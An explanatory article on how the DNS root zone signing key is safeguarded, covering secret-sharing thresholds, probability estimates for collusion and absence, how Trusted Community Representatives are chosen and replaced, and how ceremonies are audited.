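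Once Verisign has the response, the crypto officers cannot take back the signatures in it. If a thief stole the ZSK in October, the published signature would expire within three weeks, but the response would already contain signatures for the same key that run into January. A thief who also had the response could keep using the stolen key until then. The DPS therefore treats signatures for future slots as confidential, and the files IANA has published from ceremony 62 include the signing logs but not the response.

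## How much protection do thresholds of three and five out of seven give?

On their own, the thresholds give only moderate protection. If one trusted person in twenty is dishonest, there is about one chance in 270 that at least three of a site's seven crypto officers are dishonest, which is enough to activate an HSM. The staff roles reduce the chance of a complete conspiracy to about one in a million, roughly the figure ICANN publishes. But that figure assumes people become dishonest independently. Even a small chance that everyone is pressured at once would affect the result more than the rest of the calculation does.

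### How to split a secret

The recovery threshold relies on secret sharing. The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, starts from the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who splits it picks a random slope, say 4, and draws a line that starts at 11 and rises by 4 at each step. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 15, 19 and 23. Holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 4 in one step, so they go back one step from 15 and get 11. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 in two steps and reach the same answer.

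Holder 1 alone has only one point, and a line through one point can start anywhere. In ordinary arithmetic, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could still work out that the secret was below 15. Shamir's method prevents this by making the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The clock must have a prime number of hours so that division always works. On a clock numbered from 0 to 28, the secret could also be 20, because adding a slope of 24 gives 44, which is 15 on that clock. Each of the 29 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so to holder 1 all 29 are still equally likely.

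A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. For five of seven, the formula is

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ (mod p)

where s is the secret, the four a's are random numbers and p is the size of the clock. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(7). Any five points fix the curve, and its value at zero is the secret. With four points, every possible secret is still equally likely, so four holders together know no more than one. Cutting a password into seven pieces would be much worse, because each piece would make the rest easier to guess.

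### What the two thresholds do

The five-of-seven threshold works by splitting the storage master key, which encrypts the KSK's backups. IANA's key management policy requires PTI to export this key using a "threshold secret sharing scheme", although it does not name Shamir's.

The HSM enforces the three-of-seven threshold as an activation rule. ICANN's DPS describes the activation data as split across the officers' cards, so the cards may well use similar mathematics. But the cards only unlock an HSM that already contains the KSK, so three officers could not sign anything with their cards alone.

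The two thresholds therefore have different weaknesses. Four recovery shares reveal nothing about the storage master key, even to someone with unlimited computing power, but an attacker who could get the KSK out of an HSM without triggering its defences would not need any of the officers' cards. However, an HSM stays in a guarded building, while five share holders who obtained a backup could try to restore the KSK to another HSM of the same type elsewhere. This is a good reason to set the recovery threshold higher.

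The distinction is less clear on the newer HSMs, made by Thales. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) confirms that IANA has deployed them to hold KSK-2024. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), the older model had separate keys for authorising use and for encrypting backups, while the Thales model has one domain key for both. The plan kept both thresholds but gave every representative a full set of credentials, including the type that crypto officers use to operate the HSM. Recovery key share holders would therefore have operating credentials at home for the first time, but they would still need the staff's help to reach an HSM.

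### Testing the one-in-a-million figure

The DPS bases its figure of less than one in a million on a "binomial probability" and a dishonesty rate of 5%. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of n people are dishonest when each is dishonest with probability p:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each officer independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that exactly three of the seven are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.356%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose three officers from seven. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven brings the total to 0.376%, or nearly 3,800 in a million. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least five of the seven share holders are dishonest is about 6 in a million. Neither threshold meets the claim by itself.

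A conspiracy to sign also needs four members of staff: an administrator, a witness and one of the two controllers for each safe. The chance that at least one of a safe's controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If there were only one administrator and one witness, the chance of a complete conspiracy would be

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.00376

which is about 0.09 in a million, comfortably within the claim.

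But the DPS sets no limit on the number of administrators or witnesses, and each additional one gives a conspiracy another chance to find a willing member. If there are a of each, the first two factors both become 1 − 0.95ᵃ. The conspirators also need to succeed at only one of the two sites. Each site has its own officers and controllers, so this roughly doubles the result:

| Administrators and witnesses (number of each) | Chance at one site, per million | Chance at either site, per million |
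|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

A real ceremony normally has two of each, so the first row is too optimistic. With three of each, the claim is true for one site but not for the two together. ICANN's figure is about right for signing but leaves little margin.

The claim is also worded too broadly, because it makes sense only for groups with a complete route to the key. It covers "any of these constellations", and the DPS lists several smaller ones, such as the administrator, witness and controller who can reach the encrypted backups. Even with just one administrator and one witness, the chance that such a trio is dishonest is about 244 in a million. The trio could not decrypt the backups without five share holders, and the chance of finding both a dishonest trio and five dishonest share holders is between one and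 two in a billion.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed 5% rate of dishonesty. A conspiracy to sign needs seven dishonest people, so doubling the rate to 10% makes one about a hundred times as likely. Even with one administrator and one witness, the chance at one site would then be about 9 in a million.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can get an officer's card without the officer. Staff willing to drill the deposit boxes would remove the last factor from the calculation, leaving a chance of at least 24 in a million. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cameras and the other people in the room, both of which make it harder for any group to act unnoticed.

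### When people are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'. This is a poor assumption for the staff, who share an employer. A court order, a corrupt executive or a threat against the organisation could affect all four at once.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of pressure that makes all the staff comply. The conspirators would still need three officers, so their chance of success at one site would be about 1% of 0.376%, or 38 in a million. That is about 400 times the figure for independent staff in the first row of the table. To keep the total below one in a million, the chance of such pressure would have to be less than about one in 4,000.

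If the same pressure also worked on the volunteers, the chance would be the full 1%, or 10,000 in a million. It would then hardly matter whether the threshold was three or five, or how many controllers each safe had. Sixteen years of ceremonies are far too few to show that the chance of such an event is below one in a million.

These figures make a strong case for having outsiders. In this example, volunteers who resist the pressure on the staff reduce the risk from 10,000 in a million to 38 in a million. Three more employees with cards would count the same in the binomial formula but would give much less protection, because they would face the same pressure as the other staff. For the same reason, the volunteers' different employers and countries matter at least as much as their number.

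The Thales HSMs have made the two sites slightly less independent, because ICANN's plan makes the officers' credentials identical at both. Under the old system, three dishonest officers could combine their cards only if they belonged to the same site, and the chance of finding three at either site was about 0.75%. If they could combine cards from the two sites, the chance would be 2.4%. ICANN considers the change acceptable because each officer's metal key still opens a box at only one site. Combining cards would therefore take dishonest staff in both California and Virginia.

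The binomial calculation counts only dishonest people, so it leaves out the chance that honest people fail together. A corrupted signing program, for example, could deceive every officer at once.

### Absence and refusal

A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes it harder to assemble enough holders and easier for a few of them to block the key. This table applies the same formula to each possible threshold for seven holders, assuming that 5% are dishonest and that each is absent 20% of the time:

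| Threshold | Enough dishonest holders, per million | Enough holders available | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 44,000 | 99.96% | 6 |
| 3 of 7 | 3,800 | 99.5% | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 190 | 96.7% | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 6 | 85.2% | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.1 | 57.7% | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | Less than 0.001 | 21.0% | 1 |

Moving from three to five makes collusion about 600 times less likely, but a shortage of holders becomes about 30 times more likely.

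Three is a reasonable threshold for signing, which has to happen every quarter. If absences are independent, PTI would expect to have fewer than three officers available for a ceremony about once in 54 years. PTI likes to have a fourth officer in reserve, and at least four would be available 96.7% of the time. PTI also asks officers in advance which dates they can attend, which should improve these odds.

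But absences are not independent either. An epidemic or a closed border could keep most of the officers at home at once. If each ceremony had a 1% chance of this, the chance of a shortage would roughly triple, from 0.47% to nearly 1.5%. Adding more officers exposed to the same disruption would not help much.

For recovery, an 85% chance of finding five holders at the first attempt looks poor, but PTI should hardly ever need them, and the signatures Verisign already has would usually give PTI several weeks to try again.

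Permanently lost shares are more serious than absences. After two losses, all five remaining holders have to take part, and after a third the shares can no longer rebuild the key. Holders prove each year that they still have their shares, which should reveal a loss before PTI needs them. IANA's policy also calls for recovery procedures for two to four lost shares, and for more than four. If three or more are lost, the procedure has to rely on something other than the remaining shares, such as an HSM that still contains the master key.

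If m of n holders must act, then n − m + 1 of them can block the action by refusing. Five of the seven officers at a site can therefore stop activation there, and three of the seven share holders can stop recovery. Four officers, a majority, cannot stop activation, because the other three can still activate the HSM. Even if five refuse, PTI can use the other site, so stopping activation at both sites takes at least ten of the fourteen officers.

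The binomial formula is not much use for estimating the chance of a boycott, because it assumes that officers decide independently. If each officer has a 5% chance of refusing, it gives about 6 in a million for five refusals at one site. But officers who refused to sign would probably be responding to the same event, such as an order they all thought improper. Shared judgement helps here, since the veto works only if enough officers object to the same thing. A group chosen for variety is harder to corrupt, but may also be harder to unite against a bad order.

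### An election with no spare key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptography, ran its 2025 annual election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so the threshold allowed for no losses.

In Helios, each trustee computes a separate share of the decryption, and the system combines these shares without needing to put the trustees' keys together. This is a form of threshold encryption, which Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define as encryption where any t of k parties can decrypt jointly and t − 1 parties learn nothing about the contents. The association had set both t and k to three.

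One trustee then lost a private key. On 21 November, IACR (2025) confirmed that the key could not be recovered and that it was "technically impossible" to obtain or verify the outcome. It called the loss an honest human mistake. The public election page showed that two trustees had uploaded their decryption shares and one had not. The association cancelled the election and started a new one that day with the same candidates, to run until 20 December.

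The original rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observed that these cryptography professionals seemed to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association said it would now require two of three trustees and give them a written procedure.

If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, requiring two of three trustees instead of all three cuts the chance of a failed count from 14.3% to 0.7%. But if each also has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the change raises the chance that enough of them will collude from about 0.01% to 0.7%. With only three trustees, no threshold protects well against both dangers. With seven trustees and a threshold of four, the same 5% rates would give about a 0.02% chance of each.

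The association could repeat its election, but it could not have made votes secret again once two trustees had read them. Its original preference for secrecy was therefore easier to defend than the embarrassing outcome suggests. A root key operator cannot as easily rank theft of the KSK against its permanent loss, because either would require a new trust anchor.

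## How are the representatives chosen, and how are they replaced?

PTI chooses the representatives from volunteers who apply. It can retire a crypto officer after five years, but a recovery key share holder can stay indefinitely. Turnover was very slow at first. Of the 21 people who held a role in November 2026, twelve were already on the lists of holders and backups that ICANN drew up in June 2010.

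### From application to appointment

Anyone can send PTI a statement of interest at any time. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets seven conditions:

1. Integrity, objectivity and intelligence, with a reputation for sound judgement and an open mind.
2. An understanding of the DNS and of how DNSSEC could affect internet users worldwide.
3. The ability to represent the broadest cultural and geographic diversity that the other conditions allow.
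4. Familiarity with domain and address registries, technical standards, policy-making and the internet's many kinds of users.
5. Willingness to serve without pay.
6. The ability to communicate in spoken and written English.
7. No connection with an organisation affiliated with root zone management, meaning PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

PTI has a lot of discretion in choosing representatives, because only the last three conditions are easy to check and the third makes more sense for a group than for one person. Strong technical knowledge is not the main factor.

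When a place becomes vacant, PTI reviews the statements it has on file and looks for people who would make the group more diverse. A successful candidate is provisional until ICANN's human resources department has arranged a background check. The candidate then signs an agreement and a declaration, and PTI publishes the person's name and country.

Many newcomers first join a pool of about ten backups, who must be ready to take over either role. They confirm their availability each year and can stay in the pool as long as they remain eligible. John Curran, whom ICANN named as a backup in 2010, became a recovery key share holder in 2024. Until 2017, PTI accepted applications only during limited periods and kept separate backups for the two roles, according to IANA's *Changes to TCR selection process* (2017).

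### An operator that picks its own witnesses

Crypto officers are supposed to watch PTI and tell the wider community whether it ran the ceremony properly. PTI's power to choose them is therefore the weakest part of the process. It could pick people who are unlikely to ask awkward questions, either deliberately or by accident, because people tend to trust the judgement of those who agree with them. ICANN's one-in-a-million estimate assumes that each officer's honesty is independent of the others', which is harder to believe when one organisation has chosen them all.

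Outsiders can't easily check for such a bias. PTI does not disclose who the candidates are, who recommended them or what it said about them, unless both sides agree. In 2010 ICANN intended to publish the exact method it used to choose the first group, but the current criteria contain no such commitment. Confidentiality is fair to unsuccessful applicants, but PTI could publish the number of applicants and their countries without identifying anyone.

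PTI also asks the representatives to promote trust in its management of the key, as well as observe it. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* describes them as ambassadors who report back that PTI is managing the key in a trustworthy way. The criteria include using suitable opportunities to increase confidence in the key's management. Neither document forbids criticism, but an officer who saw something wrong would have to report a problem when PTI hopes for reassurance.

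There is still a good case for letting PTI choose the representatives. PTI is responsible for the key, so it has to be satisfied that the people handling the credentials are reliable. No obvious electorate exists. If governments or industry groups filled the seats, they would probably send people to look after their own interests, and the 2007 argument over who controls the root could start again. PTI also has a reason to pick people with good reputations rather than unknown or obedient ones, since the volunteers are there to persuade network operators to trust the key.

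Outside bodies could choose some of the officers. Any three of a site's seven officers can activate an HSM, so an outside body would have to choose five of them to be sure of a veto. But choosing one or two would be enough to provide a witness whom PTI had not chosen. This would be an easy improvement, provided that those officers attended regularly.

### Who may not serve

In its first call for volunteers, ICANN (2010) also ruled out anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. Today's rules don't mention the department, which lost its role in root zone management in 2016.

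Neither version excludes government employees in general. Under the 2010 rule, a US Department of Homeland Security official could have applied, even though that department had paid for the plan that caused the "master key" reports. Under today's rule, a Commerce Department official could apply too. PTI could reject such a candidate, and probably would. Still, a rule against choosing US government employees would exclude very few good candidates and would reassure the people PTI most needs to convince.

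The rules also allow past connections with ICANN. Vinton Cerf, one of the first crypto officers, had chaired ICANN's board until 2007.

People more often ask whether those who work for registries are independent enough. IANA's list of representatives gives names, countries and years of service but not employers, though some of the people on it are well known in the industry. Ondřej Filip has run the registry for the Czech domain, .cz, and Hugo Salgado has worked for Chile's. Curran has led ARIN, the address registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean. The fourth condition makes such people natural candidates.

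Their employers depend on PTI. A country's registry needs it to process changes to the country's entry in the root zone, and regional address registries get their blocks of addresses from it. An officer from one of these bodies might hesitate to embarrass PTI over something minor. But these bodies would be among the first to suffer if someone misused the root key, so they have a strong interest in catching any misuse.

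Registry employees are probably independent enough for an officer's work at a ceremony, which is mostly checking that seals are intact, hashes match and the administrator follows the script. They have little reason to lie about any of that. Relying on them to oppose ICANN in a policy dispute would be riskier, because their employers might have taken a side.

### The current holders and backups

In November 2026 the 21 active representatives came from 17 countries:

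| | Crypto officers, Virginia | Crypto officers, California | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Chile, Czechia, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania | China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) |
| Starting years | 2022 (three), 2023 (two), 2024, 2025 | 2010, 2014, 2015, 2022, 2023, 2025 (two) | 2010 (three), 2017, 2022, 2024 (two) |
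| Average service | About 3 years | About 7 years | About 9 years |

Seven of the 21 representatives are from Europe. Three are American, one fewer than in 2010, and there are still too few Americans in any group to act by themselves.

The twelve backups are a less varied group. Five are from the United States, three are from the Netherlands, and the rest are from Canada, Morocco, Palestine and Taiwan. None is from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. If American backups replaced the next two non-American officers to leave the Virginia site, it would have three American officers, enough to activate its HSMs. The criteria include diversity but do not limit the number of officers from one country. A limit of two per country at each site would prevent this and be easy for outsiders to check.

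The latest appointments made the pool more American. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) described the eight new representatives ICANN announced on 18 November 2025 as a "diverse global taskforce" from four continents. They do come from four continents, but four of the eight are from the United States. Only Lodrina Cherne received an active role, as a crypto officer in Virginia. The other seven joined the backup pool and will get a key or card only if somebody leaves.

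### English, visas and the cost of attending

Officers need English because they have to follow a long script, compare English words read aloud with those on a screen, and object quickly if something is wrong. The requirement also means that PTI draws on people who can already take part in international technical meetings, which are mostly in English. The representatives vary more by country than by professional circle.

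PTI doesn't pay the volunteers for their time. The first group also paid their own travel costs until ICANN began reimbursing them in 2014. ICANN extended this support to new representatives in 2017. Under its *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN books an economy flight and a hotel and gives each traveller $300 for meals and other expenses.

ICANN's *Report on Travel Support for TCR Key Signing Ceremony Members* (2018) put the travel cost for seven people at about $12,800. The most expensive trip, at $4,062, was for Subramanian Moonesamy, an officer from Mauritius. These amounts are too small to compromise anyone's independence. But a trip takes three or four days, and an officer may have to make two a year. This is much easier for someone whose employer thinks DNSSEC is important, which is another reason to expect volunteers from registries and technology companies.

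Getting into the United States is a harder problem than the cost. IANA requires every representative, including the backups, to have valid travel documents at all times, with a US visa if they need one. In an emergency, they might have to travel with 48 to 72 hours' notice. ICANN asks anyone who needs a visa to contact its travel staff at least 90 days before a ceremony, so a representative whose visa had expired could not get there in time.

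Eight of the listed holders are from countries whose citizens normally need a visa for a short visit to the United States. Four are crypto officers in California, two are crypto officers in Virginia, and two are recovery key share holders. If the United States refused entry to all eight, three officers would be left in California and five share holders worldwide, exactly the number needed in each case. Virginia would still have more officers than it needs.

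Recent US travel bans have made this less hypothetical. A proclamation in December 2025 suspended visitor visas for nationals of Tanzania and Zimbabwe from the start of 2026, and suspended entry for people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. IANA lists one officer for the California site under Tanzania, one for the Virginia site under Zimbabwe and one backup under Palestine. President Trump's earlier order, in June 2025, named no country on IANA's list.

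The order may not have kept these three people out. It exempted anyone who already had a valid visa, and it was based on nationality, which IANA's list may not show. The criteria call for publishing each person's country of residence, but IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says the country of citizenship will be published.

Losing one officer at each site would be manageable. If each remaining officer had a 20% chance of being absent, the chance of having fewer than three at a ceremony would rise from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The damage to recruitment could be worse. An engineer from Iran may satisfy all seven criteria but fail the travel requirement because they can't get a visa. PTI therefore can't recruit from some of the countries where distrust of an American key is greatest. A site abroad, unlike another in the United States, might solve this, though there are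 other objections to it.

### From one-year terms to fifteen years

The first representatives signed up for a year, and IANA later admitted that it had expected to replace them more often than it did. By the end of 2021 only five of the 21 places had changed hands, each of them once. PTI filled another 14 places in the next four years:

| Period | New crypto officers | New recovery key share holders | Newcomers who had been backups since 2010 |
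|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to 2021 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the last column shows, every new holder for more than eleven years came from the backups chosen in 2010. Pia Gruvö and Ondřej Filip, who became officers in 2022, were among the first from outside the 2010 selection.

PTI introduced compulsory retirement in 2017, after respondents to a public consultation called for term limits. PTI decides when to use this power. The pandemic may explain why it made little difference in 2020 and 2021, but no representatives were replaced in 2018 or 2019 either.

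Under the current rules, PTI may require a crypto officer who has served for more than five years to retire. It may retire at most one officer for this reason at each scheduled ceremony, so that experienced people remain. The longest-serving officer goes first. If two have served equally long, PTI retires the one who has attended fewer ceremonies. If they are also equal on attendance, it retires the one who has been away longest. If they are still tied, it considers which replacement would increase diversity more. A retired officer can apply to join the backups.

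If an officer resigns or becomes ineligible, replacing them takes priority over compulsory retirements at the same ceremony. This may explain why PTI has not always replaced the longest-serving person first. For example, Nicolas Antoniello left the California group in 2022 after six years, while four officers who had served since 2010 stayed on.

The fixed order of retirement gives the officers some protection. PTI decides when officers retire, and it can also dismiss an officer who doesn't attend at least one ceremony a year. But to remove a critic under the five-year rule, it would have to retire anyone who had served longer first, or break an order that anyone can check against the published list. At the end of 2026, only three officers had served more than five years, all of them in California. Moonesamy, who has served since 2010, would be the first to retire. The four officers who joined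 in 2022 become eligible for retirement during 2027.

ICANN's current DPS states that crypto officers and recovery key share holders will both serve "limited terms", but the criteria set no precise limit for officers and no limit at all for share holders, who only have to remain eligible. Practice follows the criteria, since three of the seven share holders have served since 2010.

A longer term is easier to justify for share holders than for officers. Officers are witnesses, and after many years of ceremonies they may become less alert or too friendly with the staff. Share holders mostly have to keep a card safe, and each handover is a chance for the card to be lost or tampered with. But people who have held a card for sixteen years are more likely to move, fall ill or lose interest. If all three original holders became unavailable, the other four could not recover the backup.

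The consultation had also recommended letting more representatives serve at each ceremony. In 2017 PTI was still looking for a technical way to do this. The newer HSMs have removed one obstacle by accepting the same credentials at both sites, but the metal keys still tie each officer to one site. Letting officers work at either site would make absences less of a problem, but it would also make collusion easier.

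### Handing over a key or a card

Robert Seastrom was the last of the original officers in Virginia. In November 2025 he handed over to Cherne, whose appointment ICANN announced on the 18th. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* gives 13 November as the date of that month's ceremony in Culpeper. The key management procedure that IANA published in 2022 sets out how such a handover works:

1. The outgoing officer and the ceremony administrator open the deposit box with the tenant key and the guard key.
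2. The outgoing and incoming officers check the contents.
3. The staff replace the lock, or give the new officer an empty box and schedule the old lock for replacement.
4. The administrator gives the new officer two new tenant keys.
5. The new officer tests both keys, signs the logs and locks the box.

At least five people take part: the two officers, the administrator, an internal witness and a controller who can open the credentials safe. The change of lock makes the old metal keys useless, along with any copies an officer may have made. PTI can also replace an officer who has disappeared or refuses to attend by forcing the box open and fitting a new lock.

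The 2022 procedure states that representatives are "not contractually bound" to carry out their duties, so PTI relies on their goodwill. Under the criteria, officers who want to leave should still continue until PTI has found and inducted a successor.

One recovery key share holder can hand over to the next almost anywhere, not only at the two sites. The administrator and an internal witness check the serial number on the sealed bag of cards, and the new holder checks the seal. Another representative may watch. The cards themselves are not replaced, so the security of the handover depends on the bag being intact. A former share holder who had copied a card without leaving a trace would therefore still have a working share, whereas a former officer's metal key no longer opens anything.

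### After a death or a loss

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had discovered a serious flaw in the DNS, was one of the original share holders. He died in April 2021, and his place stayed empty for about a year. With six holders left, PTI could tolerate only one absence in an emergency. If each holder had a 20% chance of being unavailable, the chance of getting five together at the first attempt would have fallen from 85% to 66%.

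In September 2021 PTI added instructions for this situation to its key management procedure. The change log gives no reason, but the timing suggests that Kaminsky's death had exposed a gap. The staff must first try every known way of reaching the holder, including an emergency contact whom each holder should name in advance. If the holder can no longer serve, they must try to get the cards back and inspect the bag in a secure ceremony room. What happens next depends on what they find:

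- If the bag shows no sign of tampering, PTI can give the cards to a new holder.
- If there is not enough evidence that nobody has tampered with them, PTI should treat the shares as compromised.
- If the holder no longer has access to the cards, PTI should treat the shares as lost.

David Lawrence replaced Kaminsky in May 2022. Filip, who became an officer at the same ceremony, recorded that 14 people took part and that the work included replacing the seventh share holder. He listed no new recovery cards. Issuing them would have required all seven share holders and, under the procedure published that October, at least 16 people altogether. This suggests that PTI recovered Kaminsky's cards and gave them to Lawrence.

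According to IANA's answers to common questions, PTI starts planning to split the recovery key again only if more than one share is lost. This is reasonable if a card is destroyed in a fire, because the other six holders can still reconstruct the key and nobody else has obtained the lost share.

A stolen card is more dangerous than a lost one because the thief would need only four more shares instead of five. If each of the six remaining holders has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least four are is about 86 in a million, compared with 6 in a million for at least five of seven. The thief would also need the encrypted backup, so a single theft would not be an emergency by itself. But it should be enough reason to issue new cards, and IANA's public answer doesn't distinguish theft from ordinary loss.

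### New cards for everyone in 2024

Issuing new recovery shares takes much more work than handing an existing share to a new holder. PTI has to generate a new storage master key, split it into shares and install it in the HSMs at both sites, and all seven holders must attend. Under Shamir's method, the new shares are points on a new curve, so an old share can't be combined with them. Once PTI has destroyed every backup that the old key can decrypt, a copy of an old card is useless.

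PTI reissued the recovery credentials in Culpeper on 25 April 2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* also lists two share holder replacements. Sebastian Castro of New Zealand replaced Moussa Guebre of Burkina Faso, and Curran replaced Norm Ritchie of Canada. As a result, no recovery share holder now comes from Africa.

PTI had another reason to bring the holders together that week. A year earlier, it had learned that the manufacturer of its HSMs would stop making them. On the Thales replacement model, duplicate sets of credentials have to be made at the same time as the originals. ICANN therefore planned to produce sets for all the representatives when it set up the first device, on the day before or after the regular ceremony. The plan required all seven share holders and all seven Virginia officers to attend in person. The California officers could follow remotely and would collect their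 credentials at their own site in the next quarter.

That meant bringing 14 volunteers to a small town in Virginia, when an ordinary ceremony needs three. PTI had months to arrange flights and visas. If someone stole several of the cards, PTI would need all seven share holders again to replace them, with much less time to get them there.

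## Who checks the ceremonies and the representatives?

Anyone can check much of what happens at a ceremony, because PTI publishes the video, scripts, logs and software. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what happens at the two sites between ceremonies, so they rely on PTI, ICANN and an accounting firm that audits the operation once a year. All sixteen audits so far have been clean, which is good evidence that PTI follows its own rules but weaker evidence that nobody has ever used the key in secret. PTI also checks the volunteers who serve as community representatives.

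### What anyone can see

A ceremony is a public event. According to IANA, there is room for a few observers in person, and everyone else can watch the live broadcast with the draft script in front of them. For ceremony 62, IANA has also published:

- the proposed script and the annotated one
- about 11 gigabytes of footage from three audit cameras, separate from the broadcast
- logs from the signing computer, the HSM and each of the four signing runs
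- the signing computer's operating system, with its hash
- a certificate for the destruction of two old HSMs.

The internal witness annotates the script, which is the official log of the ceremony under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025). A viewer can compare the annotated script with the proposed one to find any departures, then watch the video to see whether the witness recorded them accurately. The names of the signing logs include the time of each run, so a viewer can also look for those four runs in the footage and would probably notice if there were a fifth.

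A corrupted signing program could still write normal-looking logs, so it matters that outsiders can check the software too. Olaf Kolkman (2016), who worked for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, describes one such check in *25th DNS Root Key Ceremony*. He attended a ceremony in May 2016, a few months before PTI took over the ceremonies from ICANN. ICANN replaced the discs containing the signing computer's operating system at that ceremony and was about to discard the old ones.

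1. Kolkman took one of the two old discs.
2. He calculated its SHA-256 hash on a Mac, using a common program called OpenSSL.
3. He compared the result with the hash recorded at step 12 of ceremony 7.

All 64 characters matched. No one knows how to make a different disc with the same hash, so the disc was an exact copy of the software recorded years earlier. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 26* includes that software in a file dated September 2011, so anyone can still repeat the calculation.

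Kolkman's check could not show that the software was trustworthy in the first place; showing that depends on the outside code review. The check also did not cover the laptop's other components or the HSM, and he pointed out that he had taken only one of the two discs.

For someone repeating the check on the current software, using the hash recorded at a ceremony is safer than relying only on the hash published beside the software. An intruder who replaced the software on IANA's website could also replace the hash there. Comparing the hashes from several ceremonies is safer still. PTI used the same release at ceremonies 57, 58 and 62, so all three should have recorded the same hash.

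These checks work only if somebody does them. But a dishonest employee can't be sure that nobody will, and the recordings stay online, so somebody could check a ceremony years later.

Outsiders also depend on what PTI chooses to publish. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025), the DPS is the only document about the KSK's operation that PTI has to make public. PTI first published many of the supporting procedures in January 2021, according to IANA's *News*. For more than ten years before that, people could watch the ceremonies but could not read all the rules that the staff were supposed to follow.

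### The yearly audit

The audit follows the SOC 3 (System and Organization Controls 3) framework, which produces a public report. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists three areas the audit covers: security (protection against unauthorised access), availability (the system is ready for use as promised) and processing integrity (the system's work is complete, accurate, timely and authorised).

ICANN's management first asserts in writing that its controls were good enough to give "reasonable assurance" of meeting its commitments, according to ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023. The auditor studies the system, considers what could go wrong and collects evidence. It then gives an opinion on whether the assertion is fair, but does not directly certify that the key is safe. Someone from the audit firm also attends ceremonies as a witness.

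RSM US LLP carried out that year's audit, according to ICANN (2024). ICANN's DPS requires the firm to be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, so one careless firm can't approve the handling of both the KSK and the ZSK. Verisign's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Service Organizations* names Grant Thornton as Verisign's auditor in 2025.

The audited organisation pays the whole cost of the audit. This is normal in accounting, but a firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. To limit this problem, the DPS requires a firm accredited by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards include reviews by other firms.

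IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the year ending 30 November 2025. The sixteen root key reports in IANA's archive cover the period from 15 June 2010, the day before the first ceremony, without a gap.

When an audit is "without exceptions", the auditor found no control that was missing or did not work. Exceptions to a ceremony script are less serious. They include any departure from the script, and they are common. Kolkman noted one in 2016, when a different ceremony administrator took the place of the person named in the script. Staff can depart from a script several times and still pass the audit if they handle each departure properly. The audit for the year to November 2020 was clean even though a mechanical failure had forced PTI to postpone a ceremony.

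If an audit found a serious failure, PTI's management would decide what to do after hearing from the auditor. The DPS sets a deadline only for failures that PTI considers an immediate threat to the KSK. PTI then has 30 days to write a plan and a "commercially reasonable" time to carry it out. The audit rules do not require PTI to stop using the key in the meantime or to warn the crypto officers before they next activate it. A suspected theft comes under the emergency plan instead, which sets a 48-hour limit for producing an interim trust anchor.

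The reports also appear late. The auditor signed the opinion for 2022–23 on 16 July 2024, so the public might have waited more than 19 months to learn about a failure in December 2022. PTI's internal review is quicker. At least two people from different roles must check the logs for anomalies after every ceremony, and PTI's security staff do their own audit once a year.

### Checks on the volunteers

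The background check on a new representative goes back at least three years. Under the DPS, it covers previous jobs, references, education and, where national law allows, credit records. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) adds criminal history. PTI must repeat the check at least every five years for everyone in a trusted role, including its own staff.

A background check can reveal a false CV, a conviction, or debts that might make someone easier to bribe. It does not protect against later threats to an honest person's family. It is also less thorough in countries that restrict access to personal records. Because PTI can retire crypto officers after five years, many will go through only the first check.

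Recovery key share holders must also show that they still have their cards. According to IANA, PTI gives each holder a secret phrase once a year, and the holder sends back a picture of the card together with the phrase. The phrase is meant to show that the picture is new. A clear picture should also show whether the card's sealed bag looks intact.

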